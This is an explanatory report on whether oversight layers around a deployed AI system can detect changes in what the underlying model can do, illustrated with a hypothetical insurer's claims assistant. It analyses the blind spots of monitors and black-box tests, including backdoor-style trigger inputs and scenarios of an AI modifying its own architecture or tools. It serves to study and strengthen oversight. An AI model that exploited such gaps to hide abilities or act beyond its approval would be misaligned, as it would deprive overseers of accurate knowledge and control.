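# Whether governance layers can detect capability changes in the underlying AI model

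## The model, the governance layers above it, and what counts as a capability change

Organisations that deploy artificial intelligence (AI) systems usually put controls around them. Filters block some requests and replies, automated monitors search the logs, staff approve risky actions or read samples of past conversations, and auditors visit occasionally. Each control is a governance layer, which sits above the AI model and assesses it using the information that reaches that layer. Layered oversight means using several of these controls in the hope that one will catch what another misses.

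The model can change while the governance layers above it stay the same. Many organisations rent a model over the internet and request it by name, and the supplier can change which model that name refers to. If an organisation approved a system based on what it could and could not do, that approval may then be out of date, and the organisation's controls may not detect the change.

### The model and the capability layer

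The underlying model is the trained network, which for practical purposes means its weights, the billions of numbers set during training that turn a text into a probability for each possible next fragment of text. Other software must pick a fragment, append it and run the network again until the reply is complete. In an agent, a system that carries out a task over many steps, software also gives the model tools (such as a database query or an email function), keeps a memory between steps and allows repeated attempts. This surrounding software is called the scaffold. Operators also set an inference budget, the amount of computation the system may use on a task. A model allowed to reason at length or make ten attempts can solve problems that it fails to solve in one short try.

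The capability layer sits beneath the governance layer and determines what the system can do. It consists of the weights, inference budget, scaffold and tools. Often no single party holds all of it. For example, a vendor keeps the weights on its own servers, while the customer writes the instructions and connects the tools. The customer can then list every tool its assistant may call but cannot inspect the network that determines when to call them.

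### What reaches each governance layer

*Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) reviews the usual controls for agents, which it collectively calls a "layered defense". Each control uses only a narrow input. Access control uses the agent's identity and the type of action, and typically ignores the action's content and the agent's earlier actions. A content filter can find a social security number in an email, but it cannot detect that the agent read a restricted database two steps earlier. A human approver sees one proposed action and only the context shown on the screen, often under time pressure. Instructions in the prompt make bad actions less likely but don't block or report anything.

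Governance layers also differ in when they act. Kaptein and colleagues separate checks that run before an action, which can prevent it, from checks on logs afterwards, which can only record it. Some third-party services give the customer logs but no way to intercept actions, so only the later check is possible. *AgentSpec*, a rule language for agents, is preventive, but *Think Before You Act* (2026) points out that it intercepts an action only after the agent has finished reasoning. The same paper describes Policy-as-Prompt, which turns an organisation's policy documents into instructions for a small language model that judges an application's inputs and outputs.

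| Governance layer | What reaches it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Policy filter | The text of a request and of the reply | Before the reply goes out |
| Action gate | A proposed action and its details, sometimes with the history of the task | Before the action runs |
| Human approver | A proposed action and the context on the screen | Before the action runs |
| Automated log monitor | Stored requests, replies, actions, errors and timings | Afterwards |
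| Human reviewer | A sample of the stored records | Afterwards, often with a delay |
| Auditor | Documents, policies and test results | At intervals |

The table has no row for the weights. *Layered Mutability* (Tallam, 2026) holds that governance never observes the full state x of a system, only a projection y = O(x), where O stands for whatever the logs, visible files and behaviour expose. If a system moves from state x to state x′, a layer can register the change only where O(x′) differs from O(x). Tallam writes about agents that modify themselves, but the notation applies equally well when a vendor makes the changes. The paper also scores how observable each part of an agent is, from 1.00 for a text file in which the agent describes itself down to 0.15 for changes to its weights. Tallam offers these scores as illustrations, so only their order is meaningful. That order is hard to dispute,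 because anyone can compare two versions of a text file line by line, but nobody can identify a change in ability by comparing two lists of billions of numbers that way.

### Layers that work with any model

Designers often deliberately make the governance layer independent of the model. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a layer for robots that is "formally independent of the agent model". It decides whether the agent may use a given skill, checks the request against policy, monitors the execution, rolls back failures and hands control to a human when necessary. Engineers can test and reconfigure the layer without changing the agent. In 1,000 randomised simulation trials, the layer intercepted 96.2% of unauthorised actions, and when conditions drifted during a task, it cut the rate of unsafe continuation from 100% to 22.2%. The trials measured blocking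 and recovery, but not whether the layer could detect that someone had replaced the agent's model.

*A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (Raghav, Pandi and colleagues, 2026) has the same aim for office software. Its authors all work for SuperAgentX AI, a vendor in this market, and the paper mainly proposes an architecture rather than testing one. The policy layer is meant to stay independent of any model provider or agent framework by translating events from different systems into one standard form. Each request to the policy engine has four fields: actor, action, resource and context. Suppose two models of very different ability propose the same refund on the same account in the same context. The engine receives the same request from both and, because it is deterministic, returns the same decision. An operator could add the model version to the context field, but a customer would have to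 rely on the vendor for that version.

Kaptein and colleagues come closer to checking the system itself. Each of their policies is a function π(A, P, s, Σ) that returns the probability that a proposed action s breaks a rule, given the agent's registered identity A, the steps P taken so far and a record Σ shared by all the organisation's agents. The formula treats a call to the model as another step, with a type, an input and an output. However, the registered identity includes a cryptographic hash of the agent's definition, a short code that changes if the definition does. The engine recomputes this hash at the start of every task, which would reveal a revised prompt or an added tool, but not new weights on a vendor's server, because the customer has no copy of the weights to hash and can include at most the model's name in the definition.

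This is not necessarily a defect. A control that works regardless of what the model can do does not need to detect capability changes, and much of the later argument depends on how many controls actually work that way.

### Changes in the model, in behaviour and in capability

A model has changed when its weights differ. Behaviour has changed when the system gives different outputs, or takes different actions, on the inputs it receives. A capability change is a change in what the system can do when someone prompts it well, gives it suitable tools and gets it to make a real attempt. A new model often brings all three changes at once, which is why people treat them as the same thing, but each can occur alone.

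Swapping two neurons in the same layer of a network, along with all their incoming and outgoing connections, changes the weights file and any checksum of it. The network still computes the same function, apart from rounding, so the model has changed but its behaviour and capability have not. Vendors have no reason to make this edit, but it shows that proving the weights differ does not prove that anything a risk committee cares about has changed.

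Tallam ran a small experiment on behaviour with one fixed model, GPT-4.1 mini. The agent loaded a description of itself with every request. One version asked for careful, bounded reasoning and the other for concise, decisive answers with few caveats. Tallam gave the agent five ambiguous tasks, including a suspicious payment and a vendor contract, and had a second model score the answers. With the decisive description, the score for bias towards immediate action rose from 3.0 to 6.0 and the score for awareness of uncertainty fell from 7.0 to 4.0. The weights were the same throughout, and the model could still reason carefully when given the careful description. Five tasks and one family of models are thin evidence for most purposes (Tallam calls the study a narrow proof of concept), but they are enough to show that behaviour can shift substantially without a change to the model.

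Raising an operating limit can increase a system's capability without changing the model or its behaviour on routine jobs. Suppose an agent may take at most 20 steps on a task and someone raises the limit to 200. Jobs that took a dozen steps run as before, so the logs look the same if the agent receives only such jobs. But the agent now has enough steps to complete a job that needs 150. The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists other ways to get more from a model after training, including giving it access to a command line or the internet, choosing the best of several answers, and having several copies of the model criticise one another. According to research the institute cites, such techniques can improve performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute. That range summarises work on other systems and does not predict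 the gain in any particular deployment.

In this last example, the higher limit gave the deployed system a new capability, because no user could have completed the 150-step job by any means under the old limit. The bare model's capability did not change, since its weights allowed the job all along and the higher limit only brought the ability out. Oversight applies to deployed systems, so the system's capability is the one to track. Finding a cleverly worded prompt does not change that capability if any user could already have typed it, and only raises the tester's estimate of it.

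Capability should be tracked separately from behaviour because people write rules for the abilities they have in mind. *The Two Boundaries* (2026) draws one line around the effects that a system can produce and another around the effects that its governance covers. The region of risk contains the effects that the system can produce but no rule covers. The paper contrasts AI agents with a web server, whose abilities change only when someone updates its code, so engineers can write controls for a known list of abilities. When an AI system gains an ability and the rules do not change, the region of risk grows immediately, even if nobody uses the ability for weeks.

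### Access and elicitation

How thoroughly a tester can examine a system's capabilities depends on their access to it. Black-box access lets a tester only send inputs and read outputs. White-box access lets them read the model's weights and its activations, which are the intermediate values the network computes while producing an answer, and sometimes train the model further. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) places a grey-box level between the two, at which a tester gets some internal information, such as the probability the model assigned to each fragment of its reply.

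Outside evaluators with black-box access can have fuller access to a model than ordinary customers do. Before a release, they may get a version that does not refuse requests and has the safety filters off, while customers get only the commercial product. Charnock and colleagues warn that testers limited to the commercial product cannot evaluate a model reliably, because its guardrails can hide the full extent of the model's abilities and limits on the number of requests can leave too few results for sound statistics.

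Elicitation means bringing out what a model can do through prompts, tools or extra training. A poor answer to a single plain prompt is weak evidence that the model lacks a capability, because the prompt may be at fault. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) says that companies signing the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI must use at least state-of-the-art elicitation, strong enough to match both the people who might misuse the model and the setting in which customers will use it. The institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) adds that outside evaluators should have adequate access, for example to activations and chains of thought (the model's written working).

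These duties concern model developers and the evaluators they bring in. A policy filter in daily operation does no elicitation. It only processes the requests users send, and most users of a business system have no reason to probe the limits of what it can do.

### The insurer's claims assistant

A hypothetical insurer runs an assistant that reads incoming claims, asks customers for missing documents and drafts a decision for a claims handler. The assistant always requests the vendor's model by the same name, through an API, which is an interface that lets one program send requests to another.

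The insurer has three governance layers in daily use. A policy filter checks every request and reply against a list of rules. An automated monitor reads the logs and raises an alert if error rates, refusals or reply lengths leave their normal range. Human reviewers read one conversation in a hundred. Before the launch, the insurer's testers tried to get the assistant to help a dishonest customer assemble a false claim with consistent invoices, dates and photo captions. The assistant did this badly, so the approval memo rated the risk as low and nobody wrote a filter rule for it.

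One night the vendor points the name to a more capable model, which can do the task well for anyone who asks in the right way. The insurer's code, prompts, tools and filter rules stay the same. The next morning, the assistant handles ordinary claims at least as well as before, but these good results offer little reassurance. *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026), a study of upgrades to AI components in robots and similar systems, lists cases that monitoring can miss, including an upgraded component that still succeeds at its task but works closer to its limits or has become harder to recover after a fault.

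The insurer's layers could detect any of three facts: that the model has been replaced, that the assistant now behaves differently, or that it can now do something it could not do when the committee approved it. Each layer would have to rely on the evidence it already receives. The filter receives single requests and replies. The monitor receives a stream of records and compares them with last month's figures, so a change in the usual length of replies might trigger an alert, though a new instruction in the prompt could trigger the same one. The reviewers read one conversation in a hundred and may find that the drafts have improved. An auditor who arrives in the spring will find the approved model name in both the memo and the configuration. Which of these layers could detect the switch, and from what evidence? Could any of them tell that the new model is more capable and not just different?

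## How capability can change while the governance layer stays the same

The overnight switch at the hypothetical insurer is the simplest case, because the vendor replaced the whole model. The assistant could also have gained the same ability if the vendor had trained the old model further or let it reason for longer, or if the insurer's engineers had connected it to a new database. None of these changes requires anyone to edit a filter rule, an alert threshold or the approval memo.

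### New and fine-tuned weights

Developers usually keep training a model after pre-training, the long first stage in which it learns to predict text. In later stages, called post-training, the model may attempt problems, a program scores the attempts, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Fine-tuning is also further training, often for a narrow job. Further training can leave the network's structure and interface unchanged, so any program that sends requests to the old weights can send them to the new ones.

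Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, reports that DeepSeek's R1-Zero scored 10% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, when this kind of training began, and 71% after 8,000 training steps. The extra training took about a fifth as much computation as pre-training the base model.

Epoch also compares two OpenAI models from 2024, both long superseded. GPT-4o scored 48% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and 50% on the hardest level of the MATH benchmark. At its high setting, o1 scored 77% and 95%. Epoch estimates that the additional training took less than a tenth of GPT-4o's pre-training compute, and argues that using the same amount of compute for more pre-training would have changed almost nothing. Epoch acknowledges some of the comparison's weaknesses. OpenAI has neither confirmed that it built o1 on GPT-4o nor published the training compute.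 Part of o1's gain also comes from using more compute at inference, because it reasons at length before it answers. R1-Zero is a cleaner example of what further training does to one set of weights.

OpenAI gave o1 a new name, which at least told customers that something had changed. Nothing technical obliges a vendor to do so.

### Compressed weights

Vendors have a commercial reason to compress models, since compression makes them smaller or cheaper to run. Quantisation stores each weight with less numerical precision. Distillation trains a smaller "student" model to imitate the probabilities that a larger "teacher" model produces. Epoch cites DistilBERT, an early language model that kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 40% fewer weights and 3% of the training compute.

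A figure like 97% is an average, so the losses may be larger on some tasks than on others. A compressed model could draft routine letters as well as before but become worse at flagging two invoices that share a bank account. That loss would harm an organisation that relies on the model for such checks, and a monitor that tracks error rates on ordinary claims might not detect it.

Compression can also move an ability out of reach of the controls. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) lists compression, along with inference scaling and agent scaffolds, as a way capability moves from training to deployment, because compression lets consumer hardware run what previously needed a data centre. If an employee runs a capable small model on a laptop, the requests don't pass through the company's filter.

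### Gains that need no better base model

The remaining routes mostly leave the weights unchanged. In *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains*, Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) define "non-model gains" as improvements that do not depend on advances in the base model, and sort them into three kinds.

Inference gain comes from using more computation when the model runs. In one example, a small open model, Qwen3-4B, performed about as well as OpenAI's larger o3-mini after researchers had it generate many answers and repeatedly combine them. Systems gain comes from prompts, tools, scaffolds and narrow fine-tuning. The main example is Big Sleep, a language model that Google connected to a code browser and a debugger. It became the first such agent to find a previously unknown software vulnerability. Asset gain comes from something the developer and its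 testers lacked, such as classified data, government expertise or specialised hardware. Because narrow fine-tuning counts as a systems gain, a "non-model" gain can still involve new weights.

Goemans and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, examine how these gains affect model-level governance, meaning measures based on a model's capability profile, such as tests for dangerous abilities before release. They describe three ways it fails. In an elicitation failure, the developer cannot bring out the abilities that the model will show when other people use it. In a mitigation failure, the developer finds a dangerous ability but cannot restrain it. In the third, governance deteriorates as overhang cost grows, where overhang cost is the expected harm from an ability that the tests missed.

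All of them can happen at the insurer without a new model. Its testers found that the old model was bad at assembling a false claim. If a better scaffold would have made it good at this, the memo's low risk rating rests on an elicitation failure. If the insurer discovers the ability but its filter cannot separate false claims from honest ones, mitigation has failed. The potential harm from having missed the ability increases once the insurer lets the assistant pay small claims without a handler.

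One objection is that the base model still sets the limit. Big Sleep and other well-known agents used models at or near the frontier, so on this view regulators and customers are right to watch the model. Goemans and colleagues accept that the model remains important and want other kinds of governance to complement model-level measures. They reply that cheap improvements let more people reach a dangerous result, even if the best achievable result still depends on the best model. The evidence on how much each route adds is far better for some routes than for others.

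### A larger inference budget

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measured how larger budgets of tokens, the fragments of text that a model processes, affect performance on hacking tasks. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports each model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in skilled human time, that the model has an 80% chance of completing. One recent model's horizon rose from around 40 minutes with 2.5 million tokens per task to around 4 hours with 50 million. About 8% of the tasks were solved only with budgets of 10 million tokens or more. No model completed a simulated network attack that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours until AISI allowed at least 30 million tokens. An evaluator who stopped at 2.5 million would have measured only the shorter horizon and concluded that the models could not complete the network attack or that 8% of tasks.

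The effect varies greatly with the kind of work. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, took six models from the usual published budget on each of several benchmarks to a much larger one:

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
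| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 (benchmark points) |

The small gains should be interpreted differently. SWE-Bench Pro already has a large budget, so the models had probably gained most of the benefit before the comparison began. On HealthBench, all six models levelled off within 16,000 tokens, which suggests that extra computation of this kind hardly helps there. The FrontierMath figure is based on 12 problems, and the gain varied widely between models.

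The scoring was also generous. On most of the benchmarks, a run counted as a success if any of up to 999 submissions was correct, and in half the runs the model was told after each submission whether it was right. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or last submission in the runs without such feedback, scores fell on most benchmarks. The results therefore describe what a persistent user who can recognise a good answer could obtain. That may include a dishonest claimant checking forged invoices for consistency, but not a claims handler who reads only one draft.

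If testers examine a model at one inference budget and the operator then deploys it at a higher one, the approval rests on results for a configuration that is not in use. Caparelli Piochi calls this evaluation staleness in *The Inference Gap*, a paper for the ICML 2026 machine-learning conference. The problem is worse with agents, because a single task can involve hundreds of calls to the model, each with its own extended reasoning, while the test may have covered only single calls.

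The same paper describes two related gaps. The first, threshold decoupling, affects laws that use training compute to select models for scrutiny. The EU's AI Act presumes systemic risk above 10²⁵ floating-point operations, but DeepSeek-R1 took about 3.5 × 10²⁴ to train and matched the performance OpenAI reported for o1. The second, reasoning opacity, means auditors often cannot read a model's reasoning, and the reasoning they can read may not reflect how the model reached its answer.

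Caparelli Piochi proposes that providers declare the largest budget a deployment can use, test for dangerous capabilities at that budget, and log full reasoning in high-risk applications. The argument is conceptual, so AISI's measurements are better evidence that staleness is a real problem. The declaration would work only where the provider controls the servers, because anyone who downloads a model's weights can set the budget themselves.

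A larger inference budget can raise a model's capability only so far. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, argued that a shift of computation from training to inference could have profound effects on governance. Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, tested part of that concern against benchmark data and found diminishing returns in every period. Models with more training scored higher at any given inference budget. Models needed 1.6 million tokens to match the GPQA Diamond score that models trained with ten times as much compute reached with 111,300. Ruiloba Portilla estimates that closing this gap takes 1.4 orders of magnitude more inference compute, or about 25 times as much, although the two token counts differ by a factor of only 14. By either figure, extra inference is an inefficient substitute for training.

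A higher budget will not make a weak model arbitrarily strong, which gives an operator some reassurance. But AISI measured a sixfold increase in time horizon with the model unchanged, so an approval memo written at the lower budget would have badly understated what the system could do at the higher one.

### A better scaffold or new tools

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the clearest recent measurement of how much a scaffold can add. It reports the same model's scores in two scaffolds on ARC-AGI-3, a set of small games whose rules the player must work out by playing. Astra scored 62.7% in a standard scaffold, where it could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep, and 99.9% in one that preserved its reasoning between requests and condensed long histories. The 99.9% run also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

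More reasoning does not explain the difference. Astra scored 96.7% in the second scaffold with its reasoning effort set to none, 34 points above its score at maximum effort in the standard one, according to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed a similar effect. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes the gain to retaining the model's reasoning and condensing its history.

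These games reward memory more than most office work does, so a change of scaffold is unlikely to add 37 points to an insurance assistant's score. The result could also mean that the standard scaffold held the model back. Either way, a committee that approved the system based on the lower score would have had no new model to review when the higher score became available.

Scaffolds cost little compared with training, and Goemans and colleagues note that a published recipe spreads freely. The insurer can at least require its own engineers to report any new scaffold they install, but if the vendor hosts the agent and changes how it handles memory, the customer may have no sign of the change except different replies.

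### Restricted data and equipment

Some capability gains depend on what an organisation connects to the model. Suppose the insurer gives its assistant access to ten years of fraud investigations so that it can draft better decisions. The files describe which patterns made investigators suspicious. An assistant that could not construct a convincing false claim from general knowledge might be able to with those files, and the vendor could not have tested for this because it never had the files.

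There is little evidence on this route. Goemans and colleagues cite research in which specialised data sets improved performance as much as a thousandfold increase in pre-training compute would. That research does not measure the effect of any restricted asset, and Goemans and colleagues concede that secrecy makes the gain very hard to estimate. Equipment raises similar difficulties. They treat robot bodies as a separate, future source of gain, since a model that previously produced only text could then act on physical objects. Few organisations hold restricted assets, so fewer deployments are at risk than with scaffolds or inference budgets.

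### Learning during deployment

In continual learning, a model keeps updating its weights while people use it. Most current language models do not do this, partly because of catastrophic forgetting, in which learning a new task damages performance on old ones. Goemans and colleagues are concerned that a model that was safe when approved could become unsafe, either because malicious users feed it harmful examples or because new learning erodes its safety training. They discuss this as a future possibility and report no measured cases.

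A system can also learn with fixed weights by saving text and rereading it later. The ARC-AGI-3 result is the nearest measured example. Astra recorded each game's mechanics as logical rules in a shorthand it had developed, and scored higher when the scaffold let it reuse earlier work. That learning took place within a game, over a short period. An insurance assistant that kept a file of lessons about which drafts its handlers accept could improve gradually over months, with no obvious point at which to repeat the approval.

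### The substrate argument

These routes share a structure that some AI safety researchers describe using the term "substrate". A substrate is the level beneath a person's work that they assume is stable and so stop thinking about. Weights are useful only within a network architecture, which runs on an operating system, which runs on hardware. A person who studies one level usually treats everything below it as fixed.

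The argument began as a criticism of mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain a network's behaviour from its internal parts. That research makes two bets: that the structure of networks will stay much the same as they become more capable, and that this structure will go on predicting what they do. Four scenarios would undermine the bets:

- Engineers change the scaffold, and new tools bring out abilities that the model already had.
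- Researchers replace the current kind of network with a different and more capable one.
- AI systems help to invent such replacements, faster than people can understand them.
- An AI system modifies its own architecture or gives itself new tools.

Governance layers depend on the same kind of assumption. The insurer's alert thresholds depend on normal replies next month resembling those from last month, and its filter rules depend on the testers' list of abilities remaining accurate. Both assumptions are about the capability layer, and the compliance department can't control whether they stay true. Monitoring the weights has the same weakness, because a new tool or a larger budget can change capability without changing the weights.

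Scaffold changes already happen and people have measured their effects, but the later scenarios are largely forecasts. The argument also barely addresses how much a particular control depends on AI capabilities staying the same. A rule that stops any payment above £500 works regardless of the model's capability, as long as every payment passes through the rule. But a rule that searches for the phrases a clumsy fraudster would use depends on the fraudster's AI assistant continuing to write clumsily.

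### Direct signs of each change

A direct sign is a record of the change itself, such as a new tool's name in a log. Longer replies or fewer errors are indirect signs. The table applies to the insurer's arrangement, in which the vendor holds the weights and the customer runs the scaffold.

| Route | Do the weights change? | Does the model name change? | Layer that receives a direct sign |
|---|---|---|---|
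| New or fine-tuned weights | Yes | Only if the vendor changes it | None, unless the vendor reports a version that the log monitor stores |
| Compression | Yes | Only if the vendor changes it | None, with the same exception |
| Larger inference budget | No | No | Log monitor, if the logs record steps or tokens; auditor, if the customer sets the limit |
| Better scaffold or new tools | No | No | Action gate, when the agent calls a new tool; auditor, from the configuration |
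| Restricted data or equipment | No, unless someone trains the model on the data | No | Policy filter, if the data appears in requests; action gate, if the agent has to call for it |
| Learning during deployment | Yes in continual learning; no if the system only saves text | No | None for the weights; log monitor or human reviewer, if the records include the saved text |

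## What a layer can and cannot infer from inputs and outputs

When a vendor replaces the weights behind the insurer's assistant and announces nothing, no layer at the insurer receives a direct sign of the change. The layers still receive requests and replies, and might infer the change from those. A short argument sets a limit on that inference:

1. A layer receives only a projection y = O(x) of the system's state x.
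2. The layer's verdict depends only on y.
3. Some changes in capability leave y the same on the traffic that reaches the layer.
4. The layer therefore gives the same verdict before and after such a change, and cannot register it.

The conclusion follows from the premises, because any rule gives the same answer for O(x) and O(x′) when they are equal. A critic therefore has to dispute a premise or deny that the conclusion matters.

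A customer who rents a model can hardly dispute that their governance layers receive only a projection. The claim about verdicts is also weaker than it may appear, because y covers all of a layer's inputs, even last month's figures if the layer stores them and the vendor's release notes if it reads them.

*AI Space Physics* (Romanchuk and Bondar, 2026) gives a clear example of a change that does not appear in an agent's inputs and outputs. An agent installs a connector to a payment system and attaches a credential that lets it deploy software, but it makes no outside call yet. The agent can now make payments that it could not make before, while its inbox, outbox and record of completed actions stay the same. An observer who receives only those records cannot tell that anything has changed.

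If the weights are new, y will seldom stay exactly the same, because a different model will usually word even routine letters differently. For the insurer, the third premise therefore has to be the narrower claim that the traffic contains nothing that displays the new ability. The conclusion is then only that the layers may detect that replies have changed, but not that the assistant can now assemble a convincing false claim.

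Romanchuk and Bondar also offer a general proof. If an observer receives at most R bits per step, it can distinguish at most 2^(Rt) histories after t steps. If the number of possible hidden states grows faster than that, at least two must produce the same history. The proof holds only under that growth assumption, as they acknowledge, and the two states might differ in some trivial way unrelated to capability, so the payment connector is better support for the premise.

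### Rare uses in ordinary traffic

Suppose one request in 100,000 uses the new ability. If requests are independent, the chance that at least one of n requests uses it is 1 − (1 − 0.00001)ⁿ, which is about 10% for 10,000 requests and 95% for 300,000.

The insurer's filter and log monitor process every request, but its reviewers read one conversation in a hundred. Treating each conversation as one request, and assuming the insurer handles 10,000 a month:

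| Layer | Share of traffic it receives | Requests needed for a 95% chance of receiving one use | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy filter, log monitor | All | 300,000 | 2.5 years |
| Human reviewers | 1% | 30 million | 250 years |

The layer must recognise the request as well as receive it. If it recognises one use in ten, p falls to a tenth of its value and the filter needs 3 million requests. The insurer's filter would recognise even fewer, since nobody wrote a rule for false claims. A dishonest customer may also ask only which dates and captions would make a set of photographs consistent, without stating the purpose.

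Real requests are not independent. A group of fraudsters might share a working prompt and send fifty such requests in one afternoon, with none in the year before or the year after. The average rate could be the same, but long quiet stretches would be more likely than the formula implies.

A month with no recognised uses is therefore weak evidence. After 10,000 requests with no recognised use, even a layer that recognises every use can rule out only rates above about 3 in 10,000 with 95% confidence, and the true rate in this example is thirty times lower than that.

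### Active probing

Instead of waiting for customers, the insurer could ask the assistant every night to assemble a false claim and have someone mark the result. The third premise therefore fails for any ability the insurer thinks to test, because the test puts that ability into the traffic. The insurer already has a suitable test from before the launch, and a more capable model might pass it on the first night if it makes a real attempt. The observation argument therefore applies to layers that only watch, and to abilities nobody has thought to test.

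Probing for an unknown or rarely triggered ability is much harder. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, considers a model that behaves exactly like a safe one except on trigger inputs, which make up a share ε of the inputs the test draws from. A test of m randomly chosen inputs contains no triggers with probability (1 − ε)ᵐ. When ε is one in a thousand, a tester needs 1,000 queries on average to hit a trigger, about 3,000 for a 95% chance and about 4,600 for a 99% chance.

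Srivastava constructs a case in which a tester gains nothing by using earlier replies to choose the next query. A random function scatters the triggers among the possible inputs, so each new query has the same chance ε of hitting one, whatever the earlier replies were. The chance of hitting at least one trigger in m queries is therefore at most mε.

This is a worst case, and most abilities are probably not like it. An assistant that can forge consistent invoices for a burst pipe can probably do so for a kitchen fire, and a partly successful reply shows the tester where to look. Customers would also, on average, hit the scattered triggers as rarely as testers do. To make the triggers rare in tests but common in use, Srivastava has to assume that someone in the deployment environment holds a secret key for generating them, which describes a planted backdoor better than an ordinary upgrade.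 The paper is a single-author preprint, and its bounds show what black-box testing cannot guarantee, not how it usually performs.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) ties the number of clean tests needed to the loss from a wrong decision. Let L be the loss from deploying an unsafe model divided by the loss from an unnecessary delay, and let O₀ be the odds, before testing, that the model is unsafe. The tests must reduce those odds by a factor of at least L × O₀. A regulator who starts from even odds and considers an unsafe deployment a hundred times as bad as a delay needs at least 915 clean tests if the harm rate of concern is 1 in 100, 9,204 if it is 1 in 1,000, and 92,097 if it is 1 in 10,000. According to the paper, the smallest of these numbers is well within current practice and the largest is out of reach.

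Counting tests can also mislead when a task has several stages. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) examines evaluations in which every run fails. These results are evidence about single attempts from a prepared starting point, but users may try many times. The same record of zero successes can therefore support quite different statements about risk in use, depending on how much progress a failure erases. A claimant who gets a poor third document from the assistant can keep the first two and ask again, so the risk grows faster with repeated attempts than if each failure meant starting over.

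Published results don't always allow a reader to make these calculations. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) compares zero or near-zero results that AI developers have reported. OpenAI's result covers repeated runs of one task, Anthropic's counts challenge tasks with 30 attempts at each, and the report on Google's Gemini counts a challenge as solved if any of 5 to 30 attempts succeeds. The paper adds that a reported 0% without a number of trials or a rounding rule does not establish that no event occurred. The comparison covers one selected claim per developer, so it does not show how common incomplete reporting is.

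Probing works best when the test requests resemble real ones. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) estimates how likely each test query is to produce an unwanted behaviour, then uses the highest of these probabilities to forecast the risk across a much larger number of queries. A small test can therefore help estimate the risk in a large deployment without anyone observing the behaviour itself. The method assumes that test and deployment queries come from the same kind of traffic, and the paper does not study what happens when they differ. The forecast also applies only to the model tested, so the tester would need to know that the model had been switched and then repeat the test.

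### Richer logs

The projection O depends on what people choose to record. If an operator records the list of tools, the credentials, the step limit and the tokens used, some previously invisible changes will appear in y. Romanchuk and Bondar recommend a similar approach, in which any change to an agent's permissions, tools or connections to other agents requires a recorded decision before it takes effect, even if the agent has done nothing with it. The payment connector would then appear in the record at once. They deliberately define such changes broadly and accept that reviewers will also receive some harmless reconfigurations.

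This works well for the parts of the capability layer that the operator controls. It does not help with the vendor's weights, which can change while every item on that list stays the same.

Logs can also become less accurate when the system beneath them changes. *The Two Boundaries* says a log may diverge from what happened because the logging software misses events, because its model of the system is incomplete, or because the system changes and that model does not. Suppose the insurer's monitor counts calls to the AI model as a measure of effort. If the new AI model does in one long call what the old one did in six short ones, the count falls even though the amount of reasoning may have risen. *The Two Boundaries* proposes making the record part of the control, so that no action can run without an entry. That would keep the record of actions accurate, but it would not show an ability that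 nobody has used, since there would be no action to record.

### Unused abilities

A sceptic could accept this argument but doubt that it matters, because if an ability never appears in the outputs, perhaps nobody has used it and it has done no harm, and the outputs will change when somebody does use it.

This conflates an ability that nobody has used with one whose use no layer has recognised. If one request in 100,000 uses the new ability, customers will on average have used it 300 times before the insurer's reviewers have a 95% chance of having read one such conversation. The filter and the monitor would have received all 300, but neither has a rule or threshold for them. The monitor and the reviewers also work from stored records, so even a correct alert would come after the claimant had the forged documents.

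An unused ability can also make an approval outdated. Romanchuk and Bondar describe this using reach, which they define as the set of sequences of outside actions possible within a given number of steps. Installing the payment connector enlarges that set immediately. A committee that approved an assistant without access to payments has not approved the assistant with the connector, even though both have the same history.

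The objection holds when a control works regardless of the model's ability, such as a payment limit that no payment can bypass. Failing to notice a capability change then does little harm.

### What a test result can certify

Active probing depends on someone marking the replies, and *What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) examines how the marker's limits restrict what a test can show. The theory treats anything that receives inputs and produces outputs as an agent, including models, filters and human reviewers. Two inputs are equivalent for an agent if it cannot tell them apart. This equivalence divides all possible inputs into groups called cells, which together form the agent's partition. One partition refines another if it makes every distinction the other makes, and possibly more.

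Mahran's worked example uses a judge of arithmetic solutions. Each solution has either valid or flawed reasoning and a final answer from 0 to 9, which gives 20 possible inputs. The judge reads only the final answer, so its partition has ten cells, each containing the two solutions with the same answer. In an "echo test", the judge sends a solution and accepts any reply it cannot distinguish from the original.

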